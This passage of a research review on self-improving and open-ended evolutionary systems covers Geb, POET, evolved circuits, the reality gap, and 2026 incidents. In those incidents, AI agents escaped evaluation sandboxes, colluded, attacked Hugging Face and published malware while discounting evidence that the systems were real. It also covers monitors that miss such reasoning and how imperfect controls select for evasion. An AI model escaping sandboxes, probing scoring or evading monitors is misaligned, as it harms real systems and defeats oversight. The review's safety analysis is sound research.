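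A fixed selection rule can thus do worse than chance, which is surprising given the near-tie in the Hyperagents experiment. The evidence is limited, coming from four groups of four agents, and it doesn't show that agents would choose better. People may be able to write a better rule. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes one attempt, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which is a successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine. The newer machine guides its search by a measure calculated over a clade (an agent and all its descendants) rather than by the agent's own score.

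A cautious rule for admitting variants to the archive can also backfire. Wang and colleagues replayed 16 searches with a stricter rule, which admitted a variant only if it scored higher on average than the current agent and lost little on tasks that agent could already do. The stricter rule kept the best available agent in six of the 16 cases, while the original rules had kept it in 15.

A rule that admits everything will always keep the best agent, so the team also divided each success by the number of agents the rule had kept. A rule that keeps five agents, including the best, scores one fifth. By this measure the stricter rule did worse with MiniSWE but better with Codex, where it often kept only the starting agent, which was sometimes the best. Strict admission loses little when most changes are harmful, but it loses more when a search is producing real improvements, as with the two low-scoring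 ancestors in the Darwin Gödel Machine.

### Faster adaptation, and towards what

All these experiments ran for at most a few hundred iterations on a few tasks. Lo and Zhao approach the question with a mathematical model that compares how quickly populations recover after their environment changes. Individuals choose between two actions, and in each generation only one of the actions leads to offspring. Suppose that action *a* succeeds with probability *p*, and that a fraction *f* of a lineage chooses it. A lineage that always bets on the likelier action eventually dies out, and the growth rate is highest when *f* = *p*. The growth lost by any other choice is

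*R* = *p* ln(*p*/*f*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *f*)).

If *p* is 0.8 and half the lineage chooses *a*, then *R* is about 0.19, so the lineage typically multiplies by only 82% as much per generation as the best one (e^(−0.19)). If 70% choose *a*, *R* falls to about 0.026 and the lineage multiplies by 97% as much as the best one. Adaptation means lowering *R*, and the model compares three ways to do this.

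In Darwinian evolution, each lineage keeps its behaviour, and lineages with better behaviour gradually take over. This can take arbitrarily long if the best behaviour is rare at first. In Lamarckian evolution, individuals also learn and pass on what they have learned. In agent-directed evolution, individuals generate several variants of themselves, decide how many to try, and keep the best. When learning is effective enough, agent-directed evolution is the fastest of the three and Darwinian evolution the slowest.

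This fits the evidence that systems adapt faster when agents can improve themselves and pass the improvements on. But the speed comes from learning and from testing several variants, and neither requires the agent to choose the number of variants. In the model, the best number depends on how well agents learn, how hard the problem is and how many resources each test takes. A developer who can estimate these could set the same number from outside without losing speed. A moderate error would often do little harm, because the benefit of extra variants grows slowly. In the most favourable case, it rises roughly as 2 ln *n* for *n* variants, so going from 10 to 20 helps about as much as going from 100 to 200.

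In the model, the only part of its own evolution that an agent controls is the number of variants, whereas a hyperagent can also rewrite how it diagnoses failures and makes changes. We therefore can't tell from Lo and Zhao's ranking how much a frozen meta agent would lose over a longer period.

Their result about wrong goals applies more directly, because a more capable meta agent will sooner reach whatever the evaluator rewards, even if the evaluator rewards the wrong thing. In the model, natural selection based on real outcomes can eventually correct this error, but it may be slow. The evaluator in Hyperagents is fixed, so the agents cannot rewrite the goal, but they can still exploit the evaluator's weaknesses.

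Zhang, Zhao and colleagues say that fixing parent selection and evaluation makes experiments safer and more stable but limits how far agents can modify themselves. Improvement in their runs levelled off within a few hundred iterations, and they suspect the fixed tasks and scoring may be the reason. They propose letting agents adapt their search strategy and evaluation, and later perhaps their computing environment and hardware. They also warn that sandboxing and controlled evaluation may become strained or infeasible as self-improving systems grow more capable. If agents could edit the evaluator, a rising score would no longer be good evidence of progress, so the researchers would need a separate test that the agents could not change.

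## Geb and POET: whether lasting novelty needs natural selection

Fixed tasks and scoring may explain why the Hyperagents runs levelled off. But Ecoffet and colleagues see a tension between control and creativity, which suggests a worse possibility, that every system will run out of novelty if its developer controls selection. The safeguards would then limit novelty most in long runs, which ordinary benchmarks don't measure. Two systems with unusually long records of novelty provide conflicting evidence. In Geb, the agents' own behaviour determines which of them reproduce, whereas in POET the developer's program does all the copying and removing.

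### A world without a score

The computer scientist Alastair Channon built Geb to study open-ended evolution. *Unbounded Evolutionary Dynamics in a System of Agents* (Channon, 2006) describes its world as a 20 × 20 grid that holds up to 400 agents, one per square. Each agent's genes contain rules for growing its neural network, which takes its inputs from the networks of nearby agents. The network can trigger five actions: turning left, turning right, moving forward, killing the agent in front and reproducing with the agent in front. The child goes into the square beyond the partner or, if that square is occupied, replaces the partner.

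Nothing in Geb scores the agents, and they die only when others kill or replace them. Which traits help an agent therefore depends on how its neighbours have evolved. In every run, the agents of the first dominant species turned in tight circles while fighting and mating, and signals from others of their kind kept them active. Rebels then evolved, which detected those signals and turned to face the circling agents.

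Channon gave up less control in Geb than Ray did in Tierra. Geb's agents determine when they reproduce and with whom, but the program combines the parents' genes, flips one bit and places the child, and no agent can alter that procedure. Any lasting novelty in Geb therefore arose in a sandbox, with a capped population and half the reproduction code fixed.

### Counting the genes that last

Channon tested for lasting novelty using Mark Bedau and Norman Packard's activity statistics. A component's activity is how long it has existed in the population. Channon's components were, roughly, the genes that an agent uses to build its network. Evolution counts as unbounded if total activity keeps growing and new components keep becoming significant. Both are necessary because a gene that never disappears keeps gaining activity, and random mutation keeps producing new genes.

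Genes can also last by luck. Channon therefore ran a "shadow" population alongside the real one. Whenever an agent in Geb was born or died, the program added or removed one in the shadow population too, but chose the parents or which agent to remove at random.

Channon (2001), in *Passing the ALife test*, reported that Geb was the first self-contained artificial system to pass the test. Only the fossil record had passed before, and several artificial worlds, including Tierra-like ones, had failed. He then criticised his own result because, over millions of steps, the shadow had drifted too far from the real population for a fair comparison. The test also used mean activity, which a single permanent gene can raise indefinitely. When he used the median instead and subtracted the shadow's value, activity appeared to level off.

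In the revised test, the program compares the two populations every 1,000 steps and then resets the shadow to match the real one. A gene's score is

*a* = Σ (*R* − *S*),

where *R* is 1 if the gene is present in Geb at a given comparison and 0 if not, and *S* is the same for the shadow. A gene present in Geb at 2,000 comparisons but missing from the shadow at 60 of them scores 60. A useless gene is as likely to lose points as to gain them, so the lowest scores show how far chance can carry a gene. No score in any run fell as low as −30, and Channon counted a gene as significant once it reached 30.

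On this test, the median score in a typical run kept rising and new significant genes kept appearing. In three of the 20 runs the population nearly died out, and in two others the only remaining species stopped reproducing. Channon blames both problems on the small population. Stout and Spector tried to build deliberately unlifelike systems that would pass the test and failed, which is some evidence that the test isn't trivial.

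### What the statistics miss

The scores show that genes persist more than they would by chance, but not what the genes do. Channon concedes that the later networks are practically impossible to understand. He could say only that later species resembled earlier ones and differed from them, so most of the behaviours anyone has described come from early in the runs.

In *An Overview of Open-Ended Evolution*, Packard, Bedau and colleagues (2019) define one type of open-endedness as the continuing production of "interesting" new entities, though they acknowledge that "interesting" is vague and subjective. They need a qualifier like this because Hintze had built a very simple system that produces new entities indefinitely, all of them statistically much alike.

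The result also depends on what the researcher counts. Channon first counted whole genetic rules, then switched to parts of rules because harmless mutations kept turning one rule into another, which cut short the original rule's activity. Researchers also have to judge whether a curve is "unbounded" from a run of finite length.

As of 2019, Geb was the only artificial system to have passed the revised test, and its designer had also designed the revisions. *A speciation simulation that partly passes open-endedness tests* (de Pinho and Sinapayen, 2026) applied the test to ToLSim, another world without a fitness function, where agents eat one another and clone themselves when they have enough energy. In 20 runs of two million steps, total activity seemed to grow without limit in eight, levelled off in four and was unclear in the other eight. Once the researchers subtracted the shadow, all 20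 runs failed, with almost no new significant genes.

The ToLSim study classified the curves by eye and counted each value of a trait, such as a speed of 3, as a gene. Counting species instead might give a different answer. But together with the earlier failures, ToLSim suggests that natural selection alone is not enough for lasting novelty.

### What a larger world adds

Channon (2019), in *Maximum Individual Complexity is Indefinitely Scalable in Geb*, ran the comparison of world sizes that is missing for Tierra. He varied the world's side length from 10 to 80 squares and the limit on neurons per agent from 20 to 160, running each combination 20 times. He measured an agent's complexity as the number of different genes that helped build its network, and recorded the highest value in the population.

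Raising either limit alone brought smaller and smaller gains. Raising both together increased complexity at every size he tried, though only logarithmically. The results fit

complexity = *a* + *b* × softmin(ln *L*, ln *N*),

where *L* is the side length, *N* is the neuron limit, and softmin is a smoothed version of the smaller of two numbers. Written out, softmin(ln *L*, ln *N*) equals ln(*LN*/(*L* + *N*)). With both limits at 20, this is ln 10, and doubling both gives ln 20. If *a* and *b* stay the same, holding the side at 20 and raising the neuron limit forever also gives at most ln 20. One doubling of both limits therefore achieves as much as an infinite increase in one.

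In Geb, a capped resource pool limits complexity, and a developer who relaxes only one cap may see little benefit. Relaxing both takes rapidly increasing resources. Each doubling quadruples the number of squares and doubles the neurons per agent, so the world can hold eight times as many neurons, yet complexity rises by only the same fixed amount. Channon thinks this growth could still produce more complex behaviour than artificial life has shown so far, but that matching nature would almost certainly require faster growth.

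### POET: the program selects without a final goal

In *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019) kept control of copying but gave up a fixed goal. POET evolves obstacle courses for a simulated two-legged robot and trains a separate neural network, or walker, for each course. It begins with flat ground and repeats three steps.

1. The program mutates courses whose walkers already do well, for instance by widening gaps or raising stumps. It discards any new course on which the parent's walker scores below 50 or above 300, and gives priority to the most novel of the rest. A score of 230 counts as a solution if the walker also reaches the end.
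2. It trains every walker on its own course.
3. It tests walkers on one another's courses. If a visitor does better than the resident, the program copies the visitor over it.

The first step uses a minimal criterion, a threshold that a variant must meet to be kept or to reproduce, and does not rank the variants that meet it. The population holds up to 20 courses, and when it is full the program removes the oldest. POET thus has central copying, explicit culling and a population cap. It also has a score, since every walker earns reward for moving forward, but it has no rule about which courses the search should end up with.

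The researchers trained new walkers directly on difficult courses that POET had created and solved. On three of these courses, the best scores from five attempts were about 18, 40 and 14. The walkers had learned to stop in front of obstacles, which avoided the penalty for falling. The researchers also trained walkers on gradually harder courses leading up to a target course, with as much computing as POET had used on it. This often worked for the easier targets but not for the hardest.

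Copying walkers between courses also mattered. In one run, a walker on flat ground had learned to shuffle on its knees. The program copied it to a course with small stumps, where it had to learn to stand up. The program later copied the standing walker back to the flat course, where further training raised its score to 349, compared with 309 for the kneeling walker after the same amount of training. When the researchers switched off copying between existing courses, POET solved none of the courses in the most difficult class. The program made all these copies centrally, so the safeguard helped produce POET's results.

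### How long POET kept going

The original POET described each obstacle course by a few hand-picked numbers, such as stump height, and measured novelty with the same numbers. It could never produce a kind of obstacle that its designers had not listed. *Enhanced POET* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2020) replaced the numbers with a small evolving network that draws the terrain and can add detail indefinitely.

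They also measured novelty by how a course ranks the walkers. A walker that holds one leg high wastes energy on flat ground and may come last, but it clears tall stumps and may come first there. With three walkers, the program converts their ranks to −0.5, 0 and 0.5. Flat ground might give (−0.5, 0, 0.5) and the stumps (0.5, 0, −0.5), which are √2 ≈ 1.41 apart. Two courses that look different but rank the walkers identically are 0 apart. A course's novelty is its average distance from the five nearest courses, including those the program has removed from the active population.

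A course counted as progress if it was neither too easy nor too hard for the full set of walkers so far and POET later solved it. The original POET's running count flattened after about 20,000 iterations, while Enhanced POET's rose almost linearly until the runs ended at 60,000. Its growth slowed slightly after 30,000 because harder courses took longer to learn. Both counts are medians of five runs.

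Wang and colleagues attribute the early plateau to the limited way of describing courses. They also changed the novelty measure and the copying rule, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause. But the new novelty measure produced no more variety than the old one when used with the old descriptions, which supports their explanation. Central copying cannot explain the difference, because both versions used it.

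*Augmentative Topology Agents For Open-Ended Learning* (2022), a later study that builds on Enhanced POET, describes the count as the amount of interesting new content. This description is generous, since a long series of slightly rougher hills could also raise the count. The developers expect the count to flatten eventually, because an obstacle course can offer only a limited variety of obstacles that a two-legged robot can cross.

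### Whether superhuman AI needs open-endedness

A loss of lasting novelty would matter most if advanced AI depended on it. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, make that claim and define open-endedness from the viewpoint of an observer. Let ℓ(*t*, *T*) be the observer's expected error in predicting the item that a system will produce at time *T*, having seen everything up to time *t*. The system is open-ended if it is both

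- novel: for every *t* and every later *T*, there is a still later *T*′ with ℓ(*t*, *T*′) > ℓ(*t*, *T*);
- learnable: for every *t* < *t*′ < *T*, ℓ(*t*′, *T*) < ℓ(*t*, *T*).

Suppose an observer who has seen ten aircraft designs predicts the 20th with an error of 4 and the 30th with an error of 6. The designs are becoming more surprising. If seeing five more designs cuts the error on the 20th to 3, the observer is also learning from them. Random static on a television fails the first condition, because once the observer has learned what static is like, later static is no harder to predict. Real systems may meet both conditions only for a limited period, and Hughes and colleagues expect POET to plateau once its agents can solve every possible terrain.

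Their argument starts from the usual definition of superhuman AI as a system that does a wide range of tasks better than any human. Such a system must find solutions that no human knows, and a fixed set of training data eventually offers it nothing new, so it has to keep generating and testing new knowledge. This is a good argument that passive training on old data isn't enough, but a weaker one against fixed objectives. Gangloff (2026) notes in *What makes a theorem interesting?* that AI disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős and formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in 2026, both in pursuit of fixed goals within existing concepts.

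The claim also doesn't imply that developers must give up control of copying. Hughes and colleagues count AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, as one example of an open-ended system. It kept finding strategies that surprised experts and that people could learn from, even though its training program controlled what it kept and its objective was always to win. They also suggest using language models to produce variants and choose among them. If humans are the observers, a system they can no longer understand fails the second condition, so it must stay understandable to remain open-ended.

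### A language model as the judge of what is interesting

Enhanced POET measures novelty by ranking agents, so it needs many of them. *OMNI* (2023) introduced a more general method that uses a language model to judge which tasks are worth learning. In its successor, *OMNI-EPIC* (2024), the model compares each new task with similar ones in the archive, and the program discards those the model judges uninteresting. The developer's program still controls selection, but nobody has to write down a fixed goal. The method can sustain novelty only if the model's judgements are good.

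Gangloff tested such judgements on pairs of theorems from Mathlib, a large library of computer-checked mathematics. In each pair, contributors had listed one theorem as a main result but not the other. A language model that saw only the statements ranked the listed theorem higher in about 76% of pairs. A simple formula based on features such as statement length and proof depth did so in 78%, and the two combined reached 81%. When the model could also see the proofs, it did about as well as the formula on two of three measures and better on the third, which used curated lists of famous results. The model dated from 2024, so newer ones may do better. The test also measured agreement with what mathematicians had already singled out, which may be a poor guide to ideas that would change the field.

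Judging the novelty of research ideas has proved harder. In *Is this Idea Novel?* (2026), models tended to find some novelty even where there was none. They mostly gave scores of 3 and 4 out of 5, and none correctly identified an idea in the lowest category. *Think-Probe-Respond* (2026) reports a similar bias towards medium scores. Estimating the model's judgement from its internal activity while it reasons was a partial remedy, improving performance by 22%. More information may not help much, since *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (2026) found no significant gain from giving a strong model unlimited web searches instead of standard retrieval.

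A judge that finds something new in every idea would let an archive fill with near-repeats, and its scores would be a poor measure of success. *StatefulDiscovery* (2026), which presents a system for open-ended scientific discovery, uses a language model to score each claim from 1 to 5 for how much it adds to a first analysis of the data. If that model shares the bias towards middling scores, its ratings could hide a slowdown.

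### Two kinds of control

Developers can give up a fixed objective without giving up control of copying. Ray gave up both in Tierra, as did Channon in Geb. POET's developers gave up only a fixed objective for the search as a whole.

| System | What determines who reproduces | Record of novelty |
|---|---|---|
| Tierra | Programs copy themselves | Stalled, in Ray's judgement |
| ToLSim | Agents' behaviour | Failed the revised test in all 20 runs |
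| Geb | Agents' behaviour | Median gene score still rising in typical runs |
| Original POET | Developer's program | Flattened after about 20,000 iterations |
| Enhanced POET | Developer's program | Still rising at 60,000 iterations |

Novelty lasted in one system where the agents controlled reproduction and in one where the developer did. It also stalled under both arrangements. The table therefore gives no reason to think that who controls reproduction determines whether novelty lasts.

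The evidence for giving up a fixed objective is better. POET solved courses that direct training could not, even with the same amount of computation, and the Avida populations rewarded only for EQU made no progress towards it, although they copied themselves freely. But POET's comparisons measured success on hard courses, which is not quite the same as lasting novelty. AlphaGo also shows that a fixed objective can keep producing surprises for a time if the opponent keeps improving. Wang and colleagues reply that no amount of playing Go will teach a system to write poetry, so the surprises stay within the game.

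None of these studies changed only who controlled copying. Channon compared Geb with random selection, and POET's developers compared it with direct training, gradual curricula and a version without copying between existing courses. The studies also measured different things, lasting genes in Geb and solved courses in POET. Researchers could apply activity statistics to POET, since these need only a record of when each component existed, but neither POET paper includes them.

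Geb's shadow population is already close to the missing experiment. Its births and deaths match those of the real population in number and timing, but the program chooses the parents. Channon had it choose at random, but it could instead favour agents with unusual genes or behaviour, without resetting the shadow to match Geb's population. If novelty then lasted as long as in Geb, lasting novelty would not require natural selection. Computing power is not an obstacle, because Channon's two sets of 20 runs took about three years in total on a single 1 GHz processor, while one Enhanced POET run used 750 processor cores for 12 days, or nearly 25 core-years. The hard part is choosing the program's rule, because a poor result might come from a bad measure of novelty rather than from central copying.

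## Evolved circuits and AI agent tests: what a sandbox costs

Geb and POET exist only in software, so evolution in them can use only what their designers put in. In 1996 Adrian Thompson, a researcher at the University of Sussex, evolved a circuit on a real chip, where it could use physical effects that engineers normally design out.

### A circuit that relied on its chip's physics

*An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes the chip as a grid of 64 × 64 simple logic cells whose functions and connections software can set. Thompson used a 10 × 10 corner, which takes 1,800 bits to configure. The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz one, holding its output at 5 volts for one and at 0 for the other. An engineer would normally time the signal with a clock, but Thompson did not supply one. Each cell responds within about 5 nanoseconds,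 whereas one cycle of the slower tone lasts a millisecond, 200,000 times as long.

A desktop PC ran the evolution, starting from 50 random configurations. It loaded each one into the chip, played ten half-second bursts of tone, and scored the difference between the average outputs for the two tones. In earlier experiments, the score recorded only whether the output was above or below a threshold, and evolution failed. The PC copied the best configuration unchanged into the next generation and bred the other 49, favouring parents that ranked higher and changing an average of 2.7 bits in each offspring. In Thompson's setup, therefore, the PC did all the copying, the population size was fixed, and the reproduction code did not change.

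After about 4,100 generations, the best circuit separated the tones cleanly, and Thompson ended the run about 1,000 generations later. At five seconds each, 250,000 tests take about two weeks, which fits his total of two to three weeks.

To find out which cells mattered, Thompson fixed as many as he could at constant values without spoiling the result. Only 32 had to stay active, and several of those had no wired path to the output. Fixing one of them badly disrupted the circuit, although no other cell used the value it computed. Thompson suspected that neighbouring cells influenced each other through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling, but he did not establish which.

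Digital designers treat a cell as a logic gate that responds only to its inputs. In a simulation built on that model, an unconnected cell cannot matter, so evolution could not have produced this circuit. Simulating every electrical interaction might have allowed it, but Thompson thought this would take too many equations to be practical for design. He also thought a human designer would need significantly more silicon for the same task. He reports no comparison with a human design or with a circuit evolved in simulation, so the benefit of using the real chip is plausible but unmeasured.

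The circuit was also fragile. It worked perfectly over the range of about 10 °C that the chip had experienced during evolution, but its output began to flicker when Thompson heated the chip to 43 °C or cooled it to 23.5 °C. Moving the best circuit to another part of the same chip cut its score by about 7%. Another member of the final population came within 0.1% of a perfect score in the new position, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance. To get a sturdier circuit, Thompson proposed testing each configuration on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and voltages.

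The circuit used real physics but was still confined. It had one input and one output, and no configuration could damage the chip. A developer can therefore keep a system away from outside computers without simulating its whole world. Robots are harder to confine this way because a real robot can break itself or hurt someone, and testing thousands of bad designs takes too long.

### The reality gap

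Roboticists usually evolve controllers in simulation and then install the best one in a real robot. Performance often drops, a problem known as the reality gap. Mouret, Koos and Doncieux (2013), in *Crossing the Reality Gap*, measured the drop with a four-legged robot whose gait depended on only two numbers, scoring each gait by the distance walked in ten seconds. Over ten runs, the best gaits averaged 1,294 mm in simulation but only 411 mm on the real robot, a drop of 68%.

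There were so few parameters that the team could map the whole range of gaits with 5,500 trials in simulation and 5,500 on the robot. Performance had four peaks in simulation but seemed to have only one in reality. Many of the simulated gaits relied on the robot's feet slipping in ways that the simulator modelled badly. An engineer would avoid a design that depends on a known weakness of the simulator, but a search that rewards only distance does not penalize such designs.

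The team then had the program learn where the simulator was reliable. Every 20 generations, it tested one gait on the real robot and compared the robot's path with the simulated one. It used these comparisons to estimate how well the simulator would predict every other gait, and it favoured gaits that were both fast and predictable. About ten real trials were enough, compared with some 8,000 in simulation. The table compares the resulting distances, reported in *Evolving a Behavioral Repertoire for a Walking Robot* (2013), with the best that Mouret and colleagues thought possible.

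| Gait | Simulation | Real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Evolved only in simulation | 1.29 m | 0.41 m |
| Evolved with about ten real trials | 1.19 m | 1.09 m |
| Best possible | about 1.5 m | about 1.5 m |

The predictable gait nearly closed the gap but was more than a quarter short of the best one. It still beat gaits that the team evolved entirely on the robot with 20 trials, so simulation is worth using despite its inaccuracy when real trials are scarce.

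More advanced evolutionary methods do not necessarily work better on real robots. Hasselmann, Ligot and colleagues (2021), in *Empirical assessment and comparison of neuro-evolutionary methods for the automatic off-line design*, evolved neural networks to control swarms of 20 small robots on five tasks, such as gathering in one place and foraging. They ran several methods, from basic to sophisticated, ten times on each task. All the methods did well in simulation, but on real robots they did at best marginally better than random movement.

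Chocolate, a more restricted method that assembles controllers from modules people wrote in advance, such as "stop" and "move towards the light", lost much less. All the methods used the same simulator, so its inaccuracies can't explain the difference. Hasselmann and colleagues attribute it to overfitting, because a neural network has more freedom to adapt to details that exist only in the simulator. Restricting what evolution could change therefore improved the results outside the simulator.

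### What narrows the gap now

*The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) surveys a field that has advanced a long way since then. Drones trained in simulation have beaten human champions at racing, and four-legged robots have learned to cross rough ground. One common remedy for this gap is domain randomisation, which varies features of the simulation, such as friction or lighting, so that a controller cannot rely on one exact setting. This is close to Thompson's plan for ten different chips. Researchers also use measurements from real robots to correct the simulator, or train controllers on simulated and real data together.

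Objects that touch, bend or slide are still hard to simulate, and so are realistic camera images. Greater accuracy takes more computing, because the program has to advance the physics in smaller steps. Aljalbout and colleagues note that perfect accuracy isn't achievable, but it also isn't necessary if the controller can tolerate the differences between simulation and reality.

Recent systems that use AI agents to improve robots also rely partly on real robots. In *From Digital to Physical* (2026), an agent called RoboCoach improved control policies for four tasks, raising the average success rate from 53% to 64% in simulation and from 51% to 68% on real robots. Training for all four tasks included data from real robots, so the result doesn't show what simulation alone would have achieved. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *RoboBridge*, evolve a robot's written procedures in simulation and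 continue on the real machine. Their program adopts a revised procedure only if it works better than the current one in tests, so the developer still controls selection after the robot leaves the simulator.

Running all evolution on real robots would avoid the simulator's errors, but *Real World Morphological Evolution is Feasible* (2020) points out that performance can still drop unless the robots evolve in the environment where they will work. Thompson's circuit had the same limitation, since it evolved on a real chip but only at certain temperatures.

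### Agents that got out of their tests

An AI agent that works with software operates on computers and networks, which a developer can copy far more exactly than friction or bending metal. But a realistic copy needs working tools and services, and any of them may give the agent a way out of the sandbox. Cybersecurity tests are especially risky because the agent is assigned to break into something.

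In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing in this way broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), from the independent AI evaluation organisation METR, reports what two METR staff and a colleague from Redwood Research learned during six days at OpenAI. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the scoring worked, rather than to steal answers. These counts are approximate because the investigators relied heavily on AI agents to read the records, and the records were missing a small part of the activity.

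OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the agents got out through a service the company had provided for installing software. OpenAI had tested the sandbox, but the agents combined several previously unknown flaws. Many of the agents were working on tasks that may have had no solution. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed.

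An internal OpenAI team saw agents reach the internet without permission in late May, six weeks before the attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several such warnings or failed to act on them.

The news led Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, Claude had gained access to the real systems of three organisations. The instructions described the exercise as a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Neither Anthropic nor the outside partner that built the exercises had noticed. In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January, and reported that a search of about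 481 million records had found nothing else as serious.

Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it had mainly blamed the faulty set-up, because the models had good reason to think the systems were simulated. After further experiments, it concluded that the models had also discounted evidence that the systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 real systems installed. The investigators reran the model from several points in that incident with stronger hints that the internet was real, and it kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous.

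These were evaluations, not evolutionary runs, but developers of self-improving agents depend on the same kind of sandbox. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, for example, ran Hyperagents in closed containers. An evolutionary run would add a further danger, because the control program would be more likely to make an agent a parent if it raised its score by getting out. OpenAI found a comparable effect in a training run that contributed to the internal research model mainly responsible for the attack. Agents in that run increasingly probed the limits of their environment, and the training reinforced this behaviour.

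### What isolation costs

A sandbox can slow a system down. Ray estimated that Tierra ran about 100 times slower on its virtual computer than it would have on a purpose-built chip. The slowdown comes from imitating one computer on another, and it doesn't grow as the programs inside become more capable. In robotics, isolation usually saves time because modern simulators can run thousands of robots at once, faster than real time.

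The best available figure for AI agents is for monitoring, which OpenAI uses to catch what its sandboxes fail to stop. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers, though the share varies widely between tasks. With that overhead, a developer on a fixed budget could run about 83% as many tests (1/1.2), a noticeable but modest loss.

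Isolation can also make the environment less realistic, though how much depends on the task. A coding agent that can install packages from a local copy and test its own work may lose very little, whereas an agent learning to use the live web would lose much of what it needs to practise on. Allowing internet access carries risks too. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions when the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave it internet access in a test. In July, Anthropic called for a wider discussion of how to weigh the realism of internet access against its risks. Neither organisation has published a figure for how much less accurate a sealed test is.

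Safety tests also have a reality gap. When Anthropic rebuilt the Mythos 5 incident as a simulation, the model took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and two newer models did so in roughly 30%. The newer models took such actions only after stating that their environment was simulated, which this time was true, so Anthropic is cautious about predicting how they would behave on the real internet. A sealed test keeps a dangerous model away from real systems, but if the model can tell that nothing is at stake, its behaviour may be a poor guide to what it would do outside.

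The largest expense in 2026 was making sure that test environments were actually isolated. Anthropic admits that it had relied mainly on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, and it paused some higher-risk training for several weeks. It now asks its partners to verify the isolation before every evaluation and to have the model itself try to escape, under close supervision and preferably inside a second sandbox. It also asks them to confirm that each task has a solution. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, though this work covered much more than sandboxes.

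OpenAI stopped some of its training for two weeks and rebuilt parts of its research systems, at what it calls "great cost and delays to frontier research". OpenAI says it held back its largest training run until 28 August, more than five weeks after it had traced the attack to its own agents. Only part of that delay was due to isolation, because the company was also improving its monitoring and alignment training, and responding to signs that its next model, Astra, might have dangerous hacking skills.

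### The cost that grows with capability

Of these costs, engineering grows most clearly as agents become more capable. Thompson needed no security team because his circuits could only change the voltage on one output. Tierra's mutants found faults in the surrounding software by accident and caused a crash. OpenAI's agents searched for faults, combined them and told one another what worked. OpenAI now applies its strictest rules to Astra and to models built for cybersecurity, and expects that it will have to keep improving its safeguards as models improve.

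Anthropic's incidents seem to have been easier to prevent than OpenAI's. Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened if the environments had been cut off from the internet as intended, and checking a connection takes little work. OpenAI's sandbox failed because of flaws that its own testing had missed. Developers can't find such flaws with a simple check, and more capable agents will find more of them.

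The risk of a break-in also grows with the number of runs. Six break-ins in 141,006 runs is about one in 23,500. If every run carried that risk independently, the chance of at least one break-in would be about 4% in 1,000 runs and 99% in 100,000. The real risk is less evenly spread, since four of the six runs repeated the same exercise. But evolutionary methods try large numbers of variants, so a sandbox that holds in a short trial may fail over many more runs.

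The loss of realism may also grow if more capable models get better at recognising tests, but there is less evidence for this. In robotics, the loss has shrunk as simulators and training methods have improved.

Automation could keep engineering costs down. OpenAI expects AI models to do most security work soon, including defending against other models, and a well-built sandbox can serve many experiments. Keeping costs down this way depends on monitors that the agents cannot mislead. When Anthropic tested its new monitors on the records of its incidents, those that block actions in real time caught the behaviour reliably. Those that review a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because they also accepted the model's argument that everything was simulated.

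## The 2026 dispute over whether partial control is enough

Claude broke into real systems in only six of the 141,006 test runs that Anthropic reviewed. In April 2026, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argued that even rare failures are too many for AI systems that can evolve, because any system that evades an imperfect control can leave descendants. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a news release from Szathmáry's institute, gives their main recommendation that humans keep central control of AI reproduction and that this control be "absolute and complete". If they are right, an imperfect safeguard is worth little even if it is cheap, and developers would have to pay for perfect ones, whose cost nobody has estimated.

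### How a leak can breed evasion

A control on reproduction removes the variants it catches. The variants it misses leave more descendants, and if those descendants inherit whatever let their ancestor escape, the population gradually fills with variants the control can't catch. Antibiotics spread resistant bacteria in this way. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry quotes the three researchers' warning that attempts to control evolving AI will select for ways around the control "unless 100% efficient".

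Stricter control selects more strongly for evasion. Suppose programs are copying themselves without permission, and each makes three copies and then stops running. A monitor deletes 99% of the copies, but about one copy in a million mutates in a way that hides it from the monitor, and its offspring inherit the mutation. The ratio of hidden to visible programs then grows 100-fold each generation, so hidden programs could go from one in a million to half the population in three generations. If a weaker monitor deletes only half the copies, the ratio doubles each generation, and the same change takes about 20 generations.

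But the odds leave out population size. Under the strict monitor, each visible program leaves an average of 0.03 surviving copies. The programs make about 31,000 copies before they die out, so the chance that even one is hidden is about 3%. Under the weak monitor, the population grows by half each generation. After twelve generations, the programs have made nearly eight million copies, and at least one is almost certainly hidden. An imperfect control can therefore be very useful if it stops nearly everything while the population is small.

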